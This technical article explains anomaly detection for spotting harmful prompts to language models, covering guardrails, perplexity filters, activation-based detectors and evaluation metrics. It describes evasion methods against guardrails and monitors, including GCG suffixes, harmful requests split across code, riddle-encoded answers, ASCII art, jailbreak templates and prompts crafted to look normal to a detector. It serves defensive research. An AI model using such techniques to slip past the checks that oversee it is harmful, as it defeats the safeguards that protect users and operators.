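# Anomaly detection for spotting rare harmful prompts in production language-model systems

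## The task: finding a few harmful prompts among millions

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that do not fit the rest of a dataset. Banks use it to look for stolen cards, and engineers use it to look for failing machines. Researchers now also apply it to the prompts that people send to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A harmful prompt is a request, however worded, that the model should not fulfil under the policy of its operator, the company that runs it. Most prompts are not harmful, and an operator may have millions of ordinary prompts but very few confirmed harmful ones. A natural approach is therefore to try to learn what ordinary prompts look like and flag whatever does not fit.

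An anomaly is a prompt that is improbable under, or far from, a reference distribution, which the detector learns from a chosen set of prompts called the reference set. A question about buffer overflows would be an anomaly against a reference set of homework questions but ordinary against a security firm's traffic. The definition does not include harm, so an anomaly detector works as a safety tool only to the extent that harmful prompts are unusual relative to the reference set.

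### The path of a prompt

When a user sends a request to a chat application, an input guardrail may check it first. A guardrail is a component outside the main model that checks prompts or responses and blocks, flags or passes them. If the prompt passes, the model generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An output guardrail may check the response while the model is generating it or once it is complete. Many operators then keep a log of the exchange for some period, and other software or human reviewers can review it.

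Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company detects misuse of its Claude models. Most of the guardrails are classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. When a classifier detects a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. People review patterns of violations before the company issues warnings or closes accounts. Separately from these real-time checks, software summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for problems that are visible only in aggregate. Investigators also compare signs of abuse, such as a spike in an account's activity, with typical usage, which is a form of anomaly detection applied to accounts rather than prompts.

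Attackers can evade classifiers that check prompts and responses separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers hid a harmful question by scattering it across the functions of a computer program, and disguised the answer by having the model use riddles or substituted names. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. To save computation, they then added a first-stage classifier that needed less of it, screened all traffic and passed about 10% to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at the first stage because they only triggered a second check. The final version of the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers run on live traffic without acting on it.

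An anomaly detector could run at any of these points. It can score the prompt before the model starts, or the response while the model is writing it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built their detector into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and found that checking every 20 tokens added less than 6% to the running time. A detector can also score logged exchanges later, when it is too late to block them and a flag can only send them to a reviewer. The operator sets the score threshold and decides what happens above it. How many mistakes are tolerable depends on that decision, because wrongly blocking a prompt denies a user an answer, while wrongly escalating one uses some computation or a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

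Wherever the detector is placed, its input is numerical, such as embeddings or activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. A separate, fairly small model usually produces it, and Ganguly and colleagues combine three such models. Activations are the internal numbers that the main language model computes while it processes a text, with a long list for every token at every layer. Using them takes little extra computation, since the model computes them anyway, but the operator needs access to the model's internals. A firm that rents someone else's model usually has to use embeddings instead.

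### What operators look for

In May 2026, a biological safety classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which has no licensed treatment, with a focus on its transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the classifier blocked all the related exchanges, but the company investigated further because of their content and because the work was to take place at a military institute. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and routed their traffic through American infrastructure to get around regional blocks. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same experiments might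 contribute to a vaccine.

A month earlier, the company had found a quite different kind of fraud. A China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which, over two weeks, about 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people who had been promised human company. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million of the messages, so this traffic was not especially rare. The studio's standing instructions to the model read like those of any role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor the money was visible in any single exchange. Anthropic makes a similar remark about a Russia-based buyer of goods with military uses, whose requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches "seem individually mundane".

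These cases show that some harmful prompts are worded like ordinary ones. They do not show how common such prompts are among harmful ones, because Anthropic presents the cases as its most notable and novel and says that they are not typical misuse.

### Why labels are scarce

The obvious way to build a guardrail is to train a classifier on prompts labelled harmful or benign, but good collections containing both kinds are scarce. *VLMGuard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises this standard objection and adds that the collections take a great deal of human work to make and must be updated as attacks and models change. The harms also have little in common. They include the virus proposal, the dating personas, and the fake leaked documents that Russian operatives made with ChatGPT (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), and a classifier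 trained on one of these won't necessarily recognise another.

Anthropic based an analysis of cyber misuse on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account may have sent many prompts, and the figure covers only one area of harm at one company. Still, 832 is small compared with the volume of ordinary traffic, which even outsiders can collect in large amounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) draws 803,108 opening prompts from five public collections.

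Benign labels also take work to produce. The researchers dropped every prompt in that pool that its source had marked as toxic, which left about 787,000, but they still found harmful content because the sources label toxicity inconsistently. Two AI models then judged each prompt as safe or unsafe, and a third settled the 18,412 cases (2.3%) where they disagreed. This panel kept 754,707 prompts, while a single judge instructed to allow only clearly benign requests kept 560,144, so the labels of nearly 200,000 prompts depended on how strict the instructions were. The strict judge removed mild profanity and role-play templates, which real users certainly send, so a detector that learned normality from the stricter set could well treat such prompts as anomalies.

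### Three set-ups that share a name

Researchers describe several quite different arrangements as "unsupervised", and the differences matter because each one asks the operator to know something different in advance.

The most common approach is a one-class detector, which learns only from prompts that someone has verified or assumed to be benign. Ganguly and colleagues fit theirs to about 40,000 prompts from three public collections of instructions for language models. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses only 200 safe prompts and the activations they produce. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) also learns from safe data. It calls its method "unsupervised" because the detector trains without harmful examples, but deciding which prompts are safe is still a form of labeling.

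Alternatively the detector learns from raw traffic, harmful prompts included. Fang and colleagues, who study prompts that combine text with images, write the distribution of such traffic as a mixture. If b(x) is the probability density of benign prompts, h(x) that of harmful ones, and π the harmful share, then the traffic has density

u(x) = (1 − π) b(x) + π h(x).

The prompts are not labelled by which part they came from. If the harmful share π is small, benign prompts should dominate every average, and harmful ones should show up as deviations from it. Fang and colleagues set π between 0.1% and 10% in their experiments. They use the deviations to sort the traffic provisionally into two groups, then train an ordinary classifier on those groups. However, they chose the method's settings with the help of 100 labelled prompts, so the procedure is not entirely free of labels.

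A further possibility is to have both a clean benign set and a pile of unlabelled traffic. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, studied this case long before chatbots, and Scott and Blanchard, in *Novelty Detection*, argue that it reduces to binary classification: train a classifier to tell the clean set from the unlabelled pile. It may seem odd that this should find harmful prompts, since most of the pile is benign. But divide the mixture above by b(x):

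u(x) / b(x) = (1 − π) + π · h(x) / b(x).

The left-hand side measures how much more typical a prompt is of the pile than of the clean set, and a classifier can estimate it without any prompts labelled harmful. The right-hand side rises with h(x)/b(x), which measures how much more typical the prompt is of harmful traffic than of benign traffic. Ranking prompts by the left-hand side therefore also ranks them by h(x)/b(x), whatever the harmful prompts look like. This requires b(x) to be the same in the pile and the clean set. If the live traffic contains a benign shift, such as a new language or product feature that the clean set lacks, the classifier will learn to pick that out as well. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) treats a modern version, in which the clean data also carry labels for ordinary categories and the unlabelled "wild" data accumulate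 without extra effort once a model is in use.

The established terms don't help much in keeping these apart, because sources define "semi-supervised" differently. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, uses "unsupervised" for learning from data that already contain outliers and "semi-supervised" for learning from clean data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the latter usage confusing and prefers to keep "semi-supervised" for cases where some labelled anomalies are also available. Blanchard and colleagues use it for learning from the clean set plus the pile. The settings also differ in at least one practical way. According to scikit-learn, methods that learn from raw data assume that anomalies lie in sparse regions and so cannot form a dense cluster, whereas methods that learn from clean data can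 handle a dense cluster of anomalies if the clean data are sparse there. The dating-app messages, millions of them from one set of instructions, might form such a cluster.

Unlike all of these, a supervised classifier trains on examples labeled harmful or benign. Cunningham and colleagues train theirs on synthetic examples that language models write to fit a list of permitted and forbidden content, so supervision is possible even when real harmful prompts are scarce. But *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes that supervised methods work only to the extent that their labels cover the unsafe prompts that actually arrive. It acknowledges a similar weakness in its own method, which may give high anomaly scores to benign prompts of kinds that are rare in the reference set.

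### Measuring a detector on 1,000 prompts

Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive, careful reviewers establish that 20 of them are harmful, and a detector flags 65.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of live traffic that is harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%. The true-positive and false-positive rates each use a single row of the table, so they don't depend on prevalence, but precision uses both rows and falls as harmful prompts become rarer.

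Contamination is the share of harmful prompts in the reference set, and is easy to confuse with prevalence, their share in live traffic. If the operator used these 1,000 prompts as a reference set without checking them, contamination would be 2%. If a filter first removed 15 of the 20 harmful prompts and nothing else, 5 would remain among 985. Contamination would then be about 0.5%, and prevalence would not change.

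All the figures for flagged prompts depend on the threshold. Researchers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on it. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The 20 harmful and 980 benign prompts in the table form 19,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the harmful prompt scored higher in 18,620 of them. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that harmful prompts tend to score as more normal than benign ones. Ganguly and colleagues also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which is the share of benign prompts flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones, or 19 of the 20 here.

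All of these measures except the false-positive rate require knowing which prompts are harmful. An operator can fit an anomaly detector without harmful examples, but needs them to test whether it catches harmful prompts.

In the table, the detector flags 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones. A flag is evidence of harm because a harmful prompt is 16 times as likely to be flagged. If the two rates were equal, a flag would carry no information about harm, however strange the prompt. Whether being unlike normal traffic is useful evidence of harm depends on the kind of harm and on whose traffic counts as normal.

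## Unusual, adversarial and harmful are three different properties

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a prompt is, but its operator wants to know whether the prompt is harmful. Unusual and harmful are easy to confuse, partly because some well-known attacks on language models look bizarre. But many attacks look ordinary, and plenty of people ask for harmful things without using an attack.

A prompt is adversarial if someone designed it to make the model or its guardrails behave in a way the operator did not intend. A jailbreak, for instance, is meant to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Whether a prompt is harmful depends on the operator's policy, and whether it is unusual depends on the reference set. An operator can revise the policy or the reference set, but doing so does not change what a prompt was designed to do.

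The table gives examples, judged against everyday English chat traffic. Most come from BELLS, a benchmark for guardrails that Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn present in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025).

| Prompt | Unusual? | Adversarial? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to do about a snake bite | No | No | No |
| How to track a person's location secretly | No | No | Yes |
| A homework question in Base64 (a code that turns text into letters and digits), or in a language that few users write | Yes | No | No |
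| A request for a hot chocolate recipe inside a jailbreak template | Depends on the traffic | Yes | No |
| A request for a science-fiction story whose characters discuss how to build a bomb | No | Yes | Yes |
| A question about selling crack cocaine, written backwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The question about secret tracking has the same form as thousands of innocent how-to questions, so a detector that uses only wording could not pick it out. Its subject may be rare, though, in which case a detector that represents meaning could. Whether the hot chocolate request is unusual depends on the deployment. For example, one of the BELLS templates tells the model to play an evil confidant, which would be very odd in a tax adviser's traffic and fairly normal on a role-play site.

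### Guardrails that react to the wrapper

BELLS classifies prompts on two separate axes, harmfulness and adversariality. It has 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 adversarial ones. When Mariaccia and colleagues sent the direct harmful prompts to LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail, it flagged none in nine of the eleven categories of harm and only one in each of the other two. GPT-4, asked whether each prompt was harmful, caught more than 95% in six of the categories. The comparison is a little unfair because LLM Guard focuses on jailbreaks, but it shows that a detector of adversarial prompts can miss nearly all direct harmful ones.

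The same guardrails also make the opposite mistake. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's blog post about the benchmark, reports that most of the specialised products classify any question in a jailbreak template as harmful, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. A successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), measures this by putting harmless requests into jailbreak wrappers and counting the resulting prompts as benign. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, against 14.2% for general language models asked to judge harm. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts in this test but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. It flagged 20.3% of plainly worded harmless requests, so most of its flags on the wrapped ones must be due to the wrapper. The exact figures deserve some caution, because one of the three collections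 of harmless prompts consists of a single sentence in hundreds of different wrappers.

The best guardrails caught most plainly worded harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard, a supervised classifier, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of the 300 benign prompts. A guardrail that has learned what harmful content is can therefore detect harmful prompts that look ordinary quite well. Nearly all the guardrails did badly on ASCII art, in which the attacker draws the words out of keyboard characters. Of 19 guardrails, 17 caught less than half of the harmful prompts in this form, and the two that did better also flagged most of the harmless ones. An anomaly detector would probably notice ASCII art at once, but it would have the same difficulty in telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

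Some operators may want to flag every jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless, because a person who tries a template on hot chocolate may well try it on something else. For them, these flags are not errors. A classifier can also learn to recognize adversarial form itself. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues trained a supervised classifier on several types of jailbreak and tested it on a type left out of training. Across five such tests, it caught between 92% and 100% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks. The keywords that marked jailbreaks included "openai", "ethics" and "guidelines", so these prompts often discuss the rules they are trying to get round. One example in the data contains no harmful request, only a template that ends with a blank for the user's question.

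These guardrails, which are not anomaly detectors, often failed to distinguish the two properties even though they were trained on labels. An anomaly detector has no labels of harm and can respond only to whatever makes a prompt different.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using an anomaly detector as a safety tool needs four things to be true:

1. Benign prompts occupy a region that a detector can learn.
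2. Harmful prompts fall outside that region.
3. Few benign prompts fall outside it.
4. Attackers cannot cheaply make a harmful prompt look normal.

The region lies in whatever space the detector measures, which may be a single number or the hundreds of dimensions of an activation. A premise can be true in one space and false in another.

There is good evidence that a detector can learn a benign region from very little data. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Isaac Llorente-Saguer fits a detector called LatentBiopsy to 200 safe prompts. About 100 were already enough for an AUROC above 0.90 at nearly every layer of the models, and the order in which he added them made almost no difference. However, the safe prompts used for fitting and testing all came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of instructions, so the result only shows that a detector can learn what that collection looks like.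 A general assistant also receives code, half-finished sentences, pasted spreadsheets and dozens of languages, and its traffic shifts when the product changes. An operator can use its own traffic as the reference set instead, but that traffic will include some harmful prompts, perhaps planted deliberately. The assumption that a detector can learn a benign region is therefore fairly safe for a narrow product, such as a bank's help desk, but much less safe for a general chatbot.

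### Do harmful prompts fall outside? The case of perplexity

Perplexity filters are a simple place to test whether harmful prompts are anomalies. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ],

where the sum runs over all t tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000. A filter flags any prompt above a chosen threshold. The reference distribution is the text on which the language model was trained, so the operator need not collect any prompts of its own.

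The filters became popular in 2023 in response to an attack called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). GCG adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the result is a jumble of word fragments and punctuation to which a language model assigns a very low probability.

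Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that a perplexity filter caught virtually all GCG prompts against five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a public set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter would flag none of those requests. By design, it detected strange suffixes but not harm expressed in plain English.

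Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found similar results in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 regular ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks scored above 1,000, but some regular prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these regular prompts were very short, while GCG prompts are long because they add a suffix to a complete request. They therefore trained a supervised classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

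That last result is to be expected, because perplexity depends on how predictable each word is from the words before it, and a person who writes a role-play in decent English produces predictable words, whatever the characters discuss. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested attacks hidden in emails that Google's model retrieves, perplexity likewise worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts. Perplexity also varied so much between prompts that any threshold would have caused many errors. The researchers concluded that a perplexity filter might help other defences but was not practical alone.

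Newer attack programs produce more fluent suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested detectors on 1,012 attacks, 812 from newer programs and 200 from GCG. They added an equal number of benign prompts with matching perplexity, so that a simple perplexity threshold would have no advantage. They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. Filters that measure perplexity in short stretches of text scored 0.74 to 0.83, depending on the language model. Their own detector, which flags a prompt when the model's uncertainty about the next token drifts upwards and stays up, scored 0.77 to 0.85. Neither range is impressive, because a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67 on this test set, where half the prompts are attacks.

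So when perplexity is used to measure how unusual a prompt is, the premise holds for adversarial prompts with unreadable text but fails for fluent jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

### A tight cluster where one expects outliers

Activations carry information about what a prompt means as well as how it is worded, so a detector that uses them has a better chance of noticing harmful content. The detectors of Ganguly and colleagues and of the local-sparsity study, which learn from safe prompts in other ways, rest on the same hope. LatentBiopsy is perhaps the simplest version. For each of its 200 safe prompts it takes the activation at the last token, in one layer of the model, and it then finds the direction c along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt with activation f(x), it computes the angle

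θ(x) = arccos[ f(x) · c / ‖f(x)‖ ],

where c has length 1. If the safe prompts have a mean angle μ and a standard deviation σ, the anomaly score rises with ((θ − μ)/σ)². An angle can therefore be anomalous because it is too large or because it is too small.

Llorente-Saguer tested this on 520 AdvBench prompts and 520 fresh safe ones, using six variants of two small Qwen language models. The AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964. Two of the variants could no longer refuse because the refusal direction was removed from their weights, and detection worked about as well in them. He used the harmful prompts to choose the best layer, but every layer gave an AUROC above 0.88, so this choice can explain only a small part of the result.

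Harmful prompts have larger angles than safe ones in one model and smaller angles in another. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, safe prompts have a mean angle of about 67 degrees with a standard deviation of 15, while harmful prompts average about 103 degrees with a standard deviation below 2. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, safe prompts average about 101 degrees and harmful ones 75, and the harmful prompts again form a cluster about 2 degrees wide. If LatentBiopsy had flagged only large angles, it would have treated harmful prompts in the second model as more normal than safe ones.

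This is not how one usually pictures outliers. The word suggests scattered points, each odd in its own way, but here the harmful prompts resemble one another far more than the safe prompts do. Harm is also much too varied for the picture to be plausible in general. It is hard to see why a virus experiment, a fake romance and a forged document should all lie within a few degrees of each other. Llorente-Saguer thinks the likeliest explanation is that AdvBench prompts follow a narrow template and so produce nearly identical activations at the last token. (An appendix muddies the matter. When he fitted the same kind of score to harmful prompts instead, new harmful prompts came out as more anomalous than safe ones, and he calls the harmful set "diffuse".)

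*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the template explanation more credible. The researchers trained supervised classifiers to separate harmful from benign prompts by their activations, and on AdvBench these were about 99% accurate. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy on the harmless versions of the AdvBench prompts fell to between 21% and 29%, because the classifiers still labelled most of them malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content to remove that structure, accuracy rose to at least 83%.

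LatentBiopsy is fitted without harmful examples, so it cannot learn the AdvBench template as those classifiers did. But it can still flag the template as unusual if Alpaca-Cleaned contains few sentences of that type. Running it on the cleaned prompts would help show whether this happens. If requests for bread recipes written in AdvBench style fell in the same tight cluster as requests for bomb instructions, the cluster would have little to do with harm.

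If some harmful prompts do form dense clusters, the idea of harm as an outlier would need some revision. Detectors that look for sparse regions in raw traffic could miss such clusters, although detectors that learn only from safe prompts would not necessarily miss them. The harmful side also differs between two models from the same developer, so an operator who changes models can't assume that harm will stay in the same direction. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* shows that one set of harmful prompts differs from one set of safe prompts in a way that can be found without labels. This finding is useful, but it is much weaker than the premise that harmful prompts in general fall outside the benign region.

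### How many benign prompts fall outside too?

LatentBiopsy reports an encouraging result on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest collection that contain alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In all six model variants, every harmful prompt scored as more anomalous than essentially all of these safe prompts, for an AUROC of 1.000. In the Qwen3.5 models, the XSTest prompts even tended to score as more normal than ordinary safe prompts. The supervised classifiers of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe XSTest prompts. A detector that has never learned to associate "kill" with harm at least avoids errors caused by that association.

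However, the perfect score is a little suspicious, because the same detector is worse at separating AdvBench prompts from bland instructions. XSTest prompts are often questions, while AdvBench prompts are typically commands, such as "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb". Since LatentBiopsy uses only the last token, even a final question mark might help it separate the two.

The results for bland instructions are more discouraging. At the threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts, between 87.5% and 92.8% of flagged prompts were harmful. Half the test set was harmful, so the false-positive rate was roughly 7% to 13%. The benign prompts came from the same collection as the reference set, so the test included no shift in benign prompts. Jain and colleagues found that their perplexity filters flagged a similar share of ordinary instructions, between 6% and 9% on average. They judged that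 losing one benign request in ten would be "untenable", although a filter might still be useful if it sent suspicious prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

The benign prompts that fall outside the reference distribution are also of predictable kinds. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in short prompts that contained non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. A filter based on perplexity would therefore disproportionately flag programmers, people with poor spelling and anyone who writes in a language that is rare in the reference distribution. Similarly, if a new product feature wraps every request in the same instructions, its prompts may well form a compact cluster away from everything in the reference set, much as the AdvBench prompts do, and a detector that relied on position alone would flag them all.

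An operator can reduce these errors by adding code, other languages and its own templates to the reference set. But each addition enlarges the region that counts as normal, which makes harmful prompts in the same language or format easier to miss.

### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knows that a guardrail flags unusual prompts has a reason to write ordinary ones. In 2023 some researchers hoped this would be difficult. Jain and colleagues modified the GCG attack program to aim for low perplexity as well as compliance, and found that it struggled to achieve both. The attack already took 513,000 model evaluations, and they argued that a defence that increases the computation required is valuable even if it can be beaten. An outside attacker also usually lacks access to the detector and must guess which prompts it will flag.

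Perplexity has not held up well as a defense, as the fluent suffixes that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested show. Jailbreaks written by hand were never much affected, because they are already fluent. A detector based on activations or embeddings may be harder to evade, because the attacker has to keep the harmful request while making the prompt resemble benign ones in the detector's representation. Experiments would have to show whether it is much harder, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt it.

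The best-known argument comes from image recognition. Researchers had spent years trying to build classifiers that resist adversarial images, in which small changes produce a wrong label. Many then turned to detecting and rejecting the altered images, which looked easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detection is not much easier.

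Suppose that an attacker can change an image by at most a distance ε. A robust detector must label the original image correctly, and for every altered version within ε it must either give the correct label or reject the image. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
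2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image that the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image and labels it wrongly, so the label must be right. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε. Being able to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the distance over which a defender can be robust. This ignores computing time, though, and the search is far too slow to run in practice.

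Even so, the theorem is useful for checking claims. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. Such claims arose mainly because most researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, which took no account of the detector. Stronger attacks later broke several of these detectors.

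Tramèr's theorem applies to prompts only by analogy, because its proof needs a measure of distance and a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. Adversarial images have such a limit because they are supposed to look unchanged to a person. But as Jain and colleagues point out, nobody checks prompts in this way, so the attacker can rewrite the whole request at any length. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector of harmful prompts. If anything, the attacker is in a stronger position here than in the case Tramèr analysed, and his complaint about fixed attacks still applies because it doesn't depend on the proof. The AdvBench prompts on which LatentBiopsy did well were written with no detector in mind. Llorente-Saguer describes prompts designed to keep LatentBiopsy's score low as the natural attack on his method, but he has not yet tested any.

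## How a detector turns a prompt into an anomaly score

An operator builds a perplexity filter and LatentBiopsy in the same way, though the two look very different. The operator chooses numbers to represent each prompt, fits a description of benign prompts, scores how badly a new prompt matches that description, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Most standard detectors are older than chatbots and work on any list of numbers. They differ mainly in what they assume about the shape of normal data.

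### Choosing the numbers

The representation that takes the least compute is a set of surface statistics, such as a prompt's length, perplexity or share of punctuation marks. These are enough to detect Base64 or a GCG suffix, but they are almost the same for "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread". *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* distinguishes low-level anomalies, such as typing errors, from semantic ones, such as a news article filed under the wrong topic. It gives the example of a photograph of a white cat, which can be more similar, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of a dog than to photographs of other cats. To find semantic anomalies, a detector needs a representation in which meaning affects distance, which is why embeddings or activations are used.

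A detector that uses activations must also choose which tokens and layers to include. LatentBiopsy uses only the last token's activation at one layer. A detector could instead average over all tokens, but then one harmful sentence in a document of 50 sentences of similar length contributes only about 2% of the average, and the document may look ordinary.

The operator must also decide what counts as one item. The review describes group anomalies, in which each item is normal but the collection is not. The Russia-based buyer's requests for price quotes and supplier searches might be an example. A detector that scores prompts one at a time is unlikely to detect such a group, so the operator would have to represent a whole conversation or account as one item.

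### Ellipsoids and neighbourhoods

Perhaps the simplest description of normal data is a centre and a spread. If the benign prompts have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the Mahalanobis distance D(x) of a new prompt x is given by

D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this means measuring each coordinate's distance from its mean in standard deviations, squaring the results and adding them up. Points with the same D form an ellipsoid around μ. Ranking prompts by D gives the same order as fitting a multivariate Gaussian (the bell curve in several dimensions) and ranking them by how low their density is. LatentBiopsy's score, ((θ − μ)/σ)², is the same formula applied to a single number, the angle θ.

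The formula assumes that normal data form one ellipsoid. Even where that is roughly true, the covariance matrix can be hard to estimate. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. An estimate from only 200 reference prompts has no inverse, so the operator can't use the formula without collecting more prompts, reducing the number of dimensions or adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix.

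A general chatbot's traffic is unlikely to form one ellipsoid, because cooking questions and Python errors have little in common. A Gaussian mixture allows several:

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where each N is a Gaussian density and the weights w add up to 1. The anomaly score is −log p(x). The operator has to choose K, the number of ellipsoids, and each one has a covariance matrix of its own to estimate.

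Nearest-neighbour methods assume that anomalies lie in sparse neighbourhoods, but they don't assume that the reference data has a particular shape. They score a prompt by its distance to the closest reference prompt, or to the k-th closest so that one stray reference prompt can't make its surroundings look normal. They don't need to fit a model, but they have to search the whole reference set for every new prompt.

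However, what counts as sparse may vary from one part of the data to another. Requests to reset a password are nearly identical, while requests for poems vary a great deal, so a distance that is large among the former may be small among the latter. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, argued that being an outlier is a matter of degree, and their local outlier factor compares each point's density with that of its neighbours. It takes four steps:

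1. Find the k nearest reference prompts to x.
2. Measure the distance from x to each neighbour y. If this is smaller than the distance from y to its own k-th neighbour, use the larger value, which reduces random variation among points that are very close together.
3. Average these distances and take the reciprocal. The result is the local density of x.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of x.

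A value near 1 means x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means it is more isolated than they are.

### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two dimensions and the reference set contains six benign prompts. Three are about cooking, at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and three are chemistry homework, at (10, 1), (10, 3) and (11, 2). A new prompt is at (6, 2), halfway between the groups. It might be a request for a chemical synthesis written like a recipe.

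The mean of the six points is (6, 2). Their horizontal deviations from it are −5, −4, −4, 4, 4 and 5, so the horizontal variance is (25 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 + 25)/6 = 19. The vertical variance is 4/6, or 2/3, and the covariance is zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is therefore

D² = (a − 6)²/19 + (b − 2)²/(2/3).

For the new prompt, both terms are zero, so it gets the lowest possible score, although the nearest benign prompt is √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 away and no benign prompt is more than 1.41 from its own nearest neighbour. The table also gives the local outlier factor with k = 2 and adds a second new prompt, at (10, 4), for comparison.

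| Point | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest benign point | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign: (1, 2), (11, 2) | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Benign: (2, 1), (2, 3), (10, 1), (10, 3) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| New: (6, 2) | 0 | 4.12 | 2.42 |
| New: (10, 4) | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

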